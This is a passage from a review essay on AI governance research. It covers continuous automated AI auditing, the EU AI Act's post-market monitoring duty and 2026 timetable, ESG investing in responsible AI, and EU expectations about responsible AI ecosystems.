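| Lee and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | 3 of 3 | 5, high |
| Sulaimon and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 of 3 | 4, medium |
| Sharma and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 of 3 | 4, medium |
| Zicari and colleagues | No | No | No | 3 of 3 | 3, medium |

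If the three essential features were compulsory, eight of the 38 items would qualify. These are six from the top band, the control loop and CERTIFAI. Some of the eight are documents, not software. They include guidance from the UK and Singapore data protection authorities, and capAI, a procedure for showing conformity with the AI Act that consists of a review protocol, a scorecard and a summary data sheet. A document can recommend continuous checks, but a company would still have to build them. Minkkinen and colleagues' conclusion that few existing frameworks are directly suitable is therefore, if anything, too generous. They call their conclusions provisional, and they chose the items through targeted searches, so their list may be incomplete.

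### Who audits the automated auditor?

Companies audit AI partly because it can be opaque and unpredictable. If the auditing software is opaque too, someone has to audit that software, and then whatever audits it, without end. Minkkinen and colleagues raise this problem and reply mainly that the auditing system should be simple and transparent, so that it is easier to check than the AI. They also suggest certifying auditing products and adapting the "three lines of defence", in which operational managers, risk managers and internal auditors all help control risk.

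A simple check works well for the invented bank, because anyone can repeat the subtraction by hand. Simple checks work less well when the norm concerns meaning. To check thousands of chatbot replies a day for truthfulness, a company may need another language model, which will make mistakes of its own. The company would then have a second complex system to audit, though a simpler check would cover less.

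The three lines of defence don't settle the matter for outsiders either, because all three are inside the organization. Minkkinen and colleagues cite Metcalf and colleagues, who found the same regress in impact assessments and argued that ending it requires a forum and a legitimate relationship of accountability. A regulator could be that forum, but Minkkinen and colleagues leave the details to others.

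CAAI also raises a worry about human oversight, because it hands part of the auditor's work to machines. Minkkinen and colleagues reply that machines can do the mechanical checking while auditors concentrate on interpretation, so a well-designed system may even increase human oversight. This is possible, but they have no evidence that organizations use the saved time this way, and a company could employ fewer auditors instead. Another risk is that an auditor who sees only the exceptions will miss any harm for which nobody wrote a check. Reading a random sample of the cases that raised no alarm would help.

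### Later proposals

Minkkinen and colleagues did not cover the technical side of CAAI. Waltersdorfer and colleagues addressed it with AuditMAI, a blueprint for CAAI infrastructure. They started from the questions an auditor wants to answer and derived their requirements from two industrial projects. In one, a federal agency used machine learning to extract key information from environmental permits, and its staff wanted to track the model's average confidence over time. In the other, small health companies stored their users' data on a shared platform, and auditors wanted to know whether the system had checked consent before collecting data for a study.

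The relevant records came in many formats and from several programming languages. AuditMAI therefore has four steps: decide what to ask, set up record collection, collect the records while the system runs, and analyse and report them. A prototype called AuditBox covers part of this process, and Waltersdorfer and colleagues still planned a full evaluation. The blueprint makes evidence easier to obtain, but judging it remains difficult. For example, a log can show that a consent check ran, but not that users understood what they had agreed to.

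Brackmann's *Keeping AI in Check*, finished no earlier than March 2026, proposes SCARPI, a cycle of four phases: define the scope, collect and assess evidence, reflect and plan, and implement the changes. He built it from a review of 57 papers and two established frameworks for IT governance and auditing. SCARPI is continuous only in the sense that the cycle repeats, so it does not meet the near-real-time part of the CAAI definition. It is strongest in how it handles audit findings. If a system breaches the agreed risk threshold, a designated body has to halt it or return it to an earlier version, and a new audit begins at once. The organization also publishes a statement of its progress, without trade secrets, which gives outsiders at least something to examine. Brackmann acknowledges that nobody has yet evaluated SCARPI in practice.

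Neither Waltersdorfer and colleagues nor Brackmann reports a trial on a general-purpose language model or an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by taking actions itself). Mökander's thesis includes a three-layered blueprint for auditing language models, but that too is a design, not a trial of continuous auditing. Agents would be an interesting test. Some norms for them are easy to automate, such as a rule that an agent must never make a payment without approval. But an agent can do so many things that its owner may not think of every rule it needs.

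### What the AI Act requires after release

Minkkinen and colleagues thought the AI Act might create demand for CAAI. They were writing about the Commission's 2021 proposal, which required providers of high-risk systems to plan how they would document performance after release. The proposal left the method largely open, and they suggested that providers could use CAAI tools.

Article 72 of the adopted Act keeps this duty, known as *post-market monitoring*. It falls on the provider, which is roughly whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The provider must actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data must allow the provider to evaluate the system's "continuous compliance" with the requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data quality, record-keeping,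 human oversight and accuracy. The provider must also write a monitoring plan and, where relevant, analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems.

CAAI is one way to meet this duty, but Article 72 does not require near-real-time checks, automation or an independent auditor. The monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks. "Continuous compliance" most naturally means that the system keeps complying, and a provider might be able to show this for a stable system with quarterly reviews.

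Access to data is another obstacle. If a software firm sells a credit model to a bank, the firm must monitor the model, but the bank holds the records of applications and decisions. Article 72 mentions data that deployers (here, the bank) may provide, which is much less than the continuous access CAAI needs.

### The timetable as of December 2026

Providers also have longer to prepare than the Act originally gave them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. Its preamble explains that technical standards and national governance arrangements were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates for high-risk systems:

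| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | General date of application of the Act |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidance on monitoring plans, with a template |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules apply to high-risk systems in the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules apply to high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices |

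The start date of the monitoring duty in Article 72 is less clear. The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes a postponement of most of the high-risk duties in Chapter III, but Article 72 is in Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement*, however, lists the monitoring duty as subject to a grace period too. This may matter little in practice, because Article 72 monitoring evaluates compliance with Chapter III requirements, and a provider can hardly check compliance with rules that do not yet apply.

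The amendment also replaced a binding template for providers' monitoring plans with guidance. The 2024 text required the Commission to adopt the template in an implementing act by February 2026. The Commission now has until September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply, to adopt the guidance. Guidance gives providers more freedom to decide what to measure, so it leaves more of the gap that Minkkinen and colleagues hoped CAAI would fill.

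Standards matter even more to CAAI, since it can only check a system against standards that exist. Under the Act, a high-risk system that conforms to published harmonised standards counts as meeting the corresponding requirements. The Commission requested these standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the first one, on quality management for AI providers, was published in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. Until they are ready, a company that wants to audit continuously has to choose many of its own limits.

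The amending regulation should make fairness audits easier by widening permission to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. The Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to do this in exceptional cases. The amendment extends the permission to deployers and to other AI systems, where strictly necessary and with the same safeguards. This partly removes the obstacle privacy rules pose to auditors, and it lets the hypothetical bank test a model it has bought instead of relying on the seller.

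The extension also makes it easier to use CAAI for lower-risk systems and ethical questions outside the Act, as Minkkinen and colleagues suggest it could be. For example, a shop's recommendation system may steer some groups of customers towards worse offers without counting as high-risk. The shop can now look for that bias more easily, but Article 72 does not require it to, so continuous auditing depends on the shop's initiative or on pressure from customers and investors.

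## Pressure from outside the organization: investors and EU policy

Investors can ask a company about AI that the law barely regulates, such as a shop's recommendation system. If they dislike the answer, they can vote against the directors or sell their shares. In *What about investors?*, Minkkinen, Niukkanen and Mäntymäki (2022) explored whether investors could use this power to promote responsible AI through *ESG analysis*, which assesses companies on environmental, social and governance criteria.

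### ESG analysis and materiality

Environmental criteria include emissions and waste, social criteria cover the treatment of workers and customers, and governance criteria cover corruption, board diversity and executive pay. Minkkinen and colleagues distinguish ESG investors, who mainly want to reduce financial risk, from socially responsible investors, who act mainly on their values. An ESG investor can consider the criteria when valuing a company, exclude some companies, or stay a shareholder and press management to change. Many investors use ratings from agencies such as MSCI and Sustainalytics.

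ESG investors concentrate on *material* issues, those relevant to a company's future financial performance. Suppose the bank from the previous section wrongly refuses 450 loan applicants. This matters to the applicants immediately, but it becomes financially material only when the bank risks a fine, a lawsuit or a loss of customers. When reporting their interviews, Minkkinen and colleagues also count issues of societal relevance as material. Under the narrower definition, an investor can ignore a harm that costs the company nothing, even though that is when the company has the least reason of its own to stop.

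The paper adopts Rogers and Serafeim's five-stage model of how issues can become material over time. In the first stage, a company does harm that nobody regards as a problem. Then a scandal or a change in social norms draws attention to the harm, stakeholders react, the industry tries to regulate itself, and legislators step in if that fails. In *Taking the responsible use of AI into account in ESG analyses*, the master's thesis behind the paper, Niukkanen (2021) concluded that AI had left the first stage. She suspected that some companies were publishing AI principles to ward off stricter laws.

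### Why involve investors?

Minkkinen and colleagues start from the point that binding rules set only a minimum, so companies decide how to govern much of their AI. Investors have financial leverage over those decisions. They also judge whole companies, whereas most audits examine one system at a time. For example, an auditor could pass a bank's credit model without learning that the bank has forty other AI systems and keeps no list of them. An investor would find this out by asking how the bank keeps track of its AI, provided the bank answered honestly.

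Investors also need a reason to care about AI governance. The paper cites a 2015 meta-analysis of more than 2,000 studies, most of which found a positive correlation between ESG and financial performance. It then describes the returns of companies with higher ESG ratings as "comparable", which is a weaker claim. Even a strong correlation would not show that good governance makes companies profitable, since profitable companies may just be better able to afford it. Studies from before 2015 also provide very little evidence about the returns from governing AI.

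### What five interviews found

Niukkanen interviewed five senior Finnish professionals between March and June 2021, for 34 to 52 minutes each. Two of them headed companies that make AI products. The other three specialized in responsible investment, at a bank, a pension insurer and an asset manager. The paper sorts their answers into three themes.

All five agreed that responsible AI was not an everyday topic for investors. They thought the material issues would differ between companies. A media company might endanger its users' privacy or trap them in filter bubbles, but these issues would hardly matter to an industrial firm's core business. Investors tended to notice AI only after something had gone wrong in public, and then began to wonder about the companies in their own portfolios.

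The interviewees knew of no standard that investors could use to measure AI's impacts, and they disagreed about whether existing ESG ratings were adequate. One of the AI company heads had found many indicators that could transfer to AI, such as those on whistleblowing. One of the investors thought the ratings fitted AI "pretty poorly".

The third theme was the governance of AI processes. The interviewees regarded a published set of AI principles as a good sign, but they differed on how far to trust it. One investor remarked that everyone believes a company follows its principles until proven otherwise. An AI company head feared that investors would tick a box for having principles and never ask about practice, and called this probably the worst possible outcome. The second view is more convincing, because writing principles is the easy part of the translation problem, and an investor who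 rewards principles alone gives companies little reason to put them into practice.

Five interviews can show that some Finnish professionals hold these views, but not how common the views are. Niukkanen's thesis contains a better clue about awareness. Of the 28 people contacted, six replied that they would not take part, and five of those six said their organizations had not yet considered the topic. The people who agreed were probably more interested than average, so the study may overstate how much investors knew. Minkkinen and colleagues present the study as exploratory and do not generalize from it.

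### Bottlenecks and places for AI in ESG criteria

The paper identifies four obstacles to judging AI through ESG analysis:

- Investors become aware of AI problems only after scandals, when people have already suffered harm.
- Metrics exist for single systems, such as the gap in approval rates, but usable metrics for whole organizations do not.
- Investors have no tools for tracing the effects of AI through supply chains, for example when a bank buys its credit model from a software firm.
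- Companies lack guidance on trade-offs, such as the one between privacy and transparency.

The lack of company-level metrics looks hardest to overcome. A bank with forty AI systems could report the share that have passed a recent bias test, and investors could easily compare it across banks. But the bank would score 97.5 percent if thirty-nine harmless systems passed and it never tested the one that decides on loans. Weighting each system by the number of people it affects would help, though investors would still depend on the bank's own figures. Minkkinen and colleagues note that companies know far more about their AI than investors do, and wonder whether specialized AI rating agencies might emerge.

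They also offer three ways to fit AI into ESG criteria. Raters could include it under the existing social and governance pillars, give it a pillar of its own, or put it in a new pillar for technology in general. The interviewees generally preferred adapting the existing criteria. One of them thought a separate theme would be justified only if AI seemed likely to cause severe damage to societies.

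The choice can greatly change how much AI affects a company's overall score. Suppose an agency scores companies out of 10, gives equal weight to every pillar and to every issue within a pillar, and lowers a company's AI score from 8 to 2. If AI is one of ten issues in the existing social pillar, the overall score falls by only 0.2 points. If AI is one of three issues in a fourth pillar for technology, the overall score falls by 0.5, and if AI is itself the fourth pillar, it falls by 1.5. An investor who reads only the overall score would barely notice a drop of 0.2, so a rater who uses the existing pillars should publish the AI score separately.

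### Does ESG suit AI at all?

Brusseau (2020), in *AI Human Impact*, argues that traditional ESG does not work for AI. It developed alongside the industrial economy, and its typical causes concern groups, such as farmers in poor countries or women on the factory floor. AI companies, by contrast, work with detailed information about identified individuals, so he argues that evaluations of them should begin with "persons, not people".

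Brusseau's best example, in *Why ESG Investing Needs to be Updated for the AI Economy*, is a skier at the top of a difficult run who receives a text message saying her health insurance premium will rise if she skis down. The message gives her more control over what she pays, but it also discourages her from taking the kind of risk that people buy insurance to be able to take. Brusseau sees no clear answer to whether this makes her freer. A standard question about equal treatment would not reveal the problem, since the insurer may send the same message to every skier.

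Brusseau proposes nine indicators instead: autonomy, dignity, privacy, fairness, solidarity, sustainability, performance, safety and accountability. An analyst scores a company on each and combines the scores into a single rating. A drawback is that a high score for performance can offset a low score for dignity. Brusseau concedes that autonomy is hard to judge from what companies publish, so analysts using his model face the same shortage of information as ESG analysts.

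Brusseau is right that some harms from AI are individual, but others show up only when someone compares groups, such as when the Finnish lender disadvantaged applicants by native language. His list of criteria includes fairness and solidarity, and he accepts that traditional ESG is not outdated. His objection therefore supports adding criteria such as autonomy to ESG analysis more than it supports replacing that analysis.

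Diverging ratings are a more practical problem. Rating agencies differ in what they cover, how they measure it and how they weight it, so one agency may consider a company sustainable and another may not. Niukkanen cites a finding by Berg and colleagues that agencies disagreed most about human rights and product safety, and AI could belong under either heading. Some divergence is acceptable if agencies openly weight the same facts differently. It is worse if they measure the same thing differently, because a company can then get a better rating by switching agencies without improving its AI.

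Minkkinen and colleagues warn against putting too much faith in investors. They point out that investors took up climate change relatively late and that the problem is far from solved.

### What investors have done since

By 2024, investors could use a framework for bringing ESG and AI together that drew on work with 28 companies. This is a much broader base than five interviews, and it should help investors ask questions that companies can answer. To find out whether high-scoring companies behave better, someone would still have to compare companies' answers with audits of their systems.

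In *The Social Dimensions of Responsible AI Deployment* (2026), the large asset manager Amundi observes that the public has paid most attention to the developers of frontier AI, but that more of the social risk in investors' portfolios comes from companies that use AI in ordinary business. Amundi expects companies to know their AI, control it, account for its impacts and govern it. It advises investors to look for evidence of meaningful human oversight, continued monitoring and a workable way for people to obtain a remedy, rather than only check that a company has principles.

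Amundi also addresses the supply-chain bottleneck, mapping social risks from the raw materials for hardware to the operation of data centres. For example, reported pay for some data labelling and content moderation has fallen below two US dollars an hour, and developers often hire these workers through several layers of contractors. Amundi wants investors to ask whether a developer's labour standards extend beyond direct suppliers to subcontracted workers. The map is less helpful on who should answer for deployment, because it lists developers as the primary actor even though Amundi explains in the text that deployers decide where and how to use AI.

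Figures that Amundi cites show that investors have little information about how companies govern AI. In research by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, only 13 percent of companies disclosed a policy to ensure human oversight of AI, and 2.3 percent had a dedicated complaints mechanism. Of the 200 major technology companies that the World Benchmarking Alliance examined, 38 percent had public AI principles, but only 12 percent explained their internal governance mechanisms, and none showed proof of a comprehensive human rights impact assessment of its AI. These figures may understate what companies do, since some policies may be unpublished, but they suggest that investors have not yet made disclosure normal.

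ESG ratings, like periodic audits, can go out of date. Amundi cites an OECD analysis of data from 143 major AI providers, in which more than 60 percent of model updates could increase systemic risk and just under 5 percent focused on improving safety and security. A company that builds its services on such a model can become riskier between annual ratings without changing anything itself.

### The EU's four expectations

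Investors rely on companies to make disclosures, auditors to carry out tests and regulators to set minimum requirements. The Turku group calls such a network a *responsible AI ecosystem*, made up of the developers, users, auditors, regulators and others who must work together to make AI responsible. *Towards ecosystems for responsible AI* (Minkkinen, Zimmer and Mäntymäki, 2021) started from the premise that these ecosystems existed mainly in people's expectations. In this respect, the paper resembles Minkkinen's earlier work in futures studies.

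The three researchers analysed five EU documents from 2018 to 2020, including the Commission's first AI strategy, the expert group's ethics guidelines and the white paper that preceded the AI Act. They found four main expectations:

- Trust is the foundation of responsible AI, and people and businesses will not take up AI without it.
- Ethics and competitiveness support each other, because ethical products win customers.
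- Europe should follow its own approach, based on values such as human dignity and privacy.
- Europe can be a global leader in responsible AI.

The expectations build on one another, so the whole plan is vulnerable if an early one fails. If trust makes people adopt AI and ethical products earn trust, then a European approach based on shared values should succeed at home, and Europe can promote it abroad.

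Minkkinen and colleagues classify the expectation about trust as cognitive, meaning a belief about how things work, and the other three as normative, meaning ideals. The normative label is questionable for the expectation about ethics and competitiveness, because when the Commission calls ethical AI "a win-win proposition", it expresses an ideal but also makes a prediction about markets that could be false. The researchers mention the criticism that talk of complementarity can obscure power and conflict.

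### Expectation work

In a second study, online in 2022 and in print in 2023, the same researchers asked how experts respond to these expectations. They introduced the term *expectation work* for deliberate action to create or negotiate such expectations. They interviewed 15 people for about an hour each, mostly researchers, AI developers and consultants. Nine worked in Finland or Germany, three in the United Kingdom, and one each in Switzerland, the United States and Canada. From the answers, the researchers derived five kinds of expectation work:

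| Kind | What the person does | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing | Repeats an expectation without adding much | If one side provides responsible AI, the other side provides trust |
| Translating | Works out what the expectation requires in practice | AI auditors need a professional association that maintains qualifications and monitors ethics |
| Extending | Adds a new vision to the expectation | Consumers could steer the ecosystem through what they buy, without a single leader |
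| Scrutinizing | Tests whether the expectation is coherent and credible | Some groups of people have never trusted their governments, so trust is a complicated basis |
| Rooting | Confronts the expectation with real-world obstacles | In big companies, commercial interests often win against transparency |

The first three kinds accept the EU's expectations and the last two challenge them, though the boundaries between kinds are not always clear. One interviewee argued that responsible AI is a global matter like climate change, so the EU and China cannot each develop responsibility on their own terms. The researchers classify this as extending the idea of European leadership, but it could equally be classified as scrutinizing that idea.

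The experts often simply repeated the expectation about trust, but none did so with the idea that Europe is a global leader. They suggested ways to achieve leadership or pointed to obstacles, such as the power of the large platforms. The published examples show a similar pattern for the idea that ethics and competitiveness support each other. One consultant observed that companies always need to hear the business case for responsible AI, which suggests that they do not already believe this.

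### Do interview answers shape policy?

Expectation work is supposed to be deliberate, so answering a researcher's questions is a doubtful example of it. The interviewees were not negotiating with the EU, and no EU official had to respond to them. The interviewers also avoided mentioning the four expectations, to see whether they came up unprompted. This kept them from leading the interviewees, but an interviewee who called trust important may have been expressing a common opinion rather than responding to an EU document.

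The researchers acknowledge part of this problem. They accept that the experts shaped the expectations only within the interview setting, and they do not trace any resulting change in the EU's position. They have produced a useful classification of how people respond to an official vision. To show that such responses shape policy, researchers could apply the classification to the comments that companies and campaigners sent to the Commission about the AI Act, and check which comments led to changes in later drafts. They could also study how the EU's expert group negotiated its guidelines, as the paper suggests.

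### How the expectations have fared

EU policy since 2020 is another test of the four expectations. The value-based approach has fared best because the EU turned it into binding law, although the law's main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

The expectation about trust has proved less accurate. The EU documents present trust as a condition for the uptake of AI, and regulation and ethical practice as ways to create it. But Amundi reports the Thomson Reuters Foundation's finding that companies are adopting AI faster than their governance frameworks are adapting. Trust may still matter in sensitive areas such as medicine, and people can trust a poorly governed product. Still, adoption has clearly not depended on good governance as much as the documents implied.

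The 2026 amendment to the AI Act eased the burden of compliance by postponing the high-risk duties, which is awkward for the claim that ethics and competitiveness support each other. A defender of the claim could fairly reply that the burden came from late technical standards, not from ethics. But legislators confident that the duties gave European companies an advantage would have had more reason to speed up the standards than to postpone the duties.

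It is too early to say whether the EU leads globally on AI regulation. It passed a comprehensive law early, but the law's high-risk rules have been postponed, so other governments cannot yet see how they work in practice. Other bodies are also setting expectations. Amundi finds that guidance from the OECD, whose members include many countries outside Europe, extends responsible business conduct to labour conditions in AI supply chains more directly than the AI Act does.
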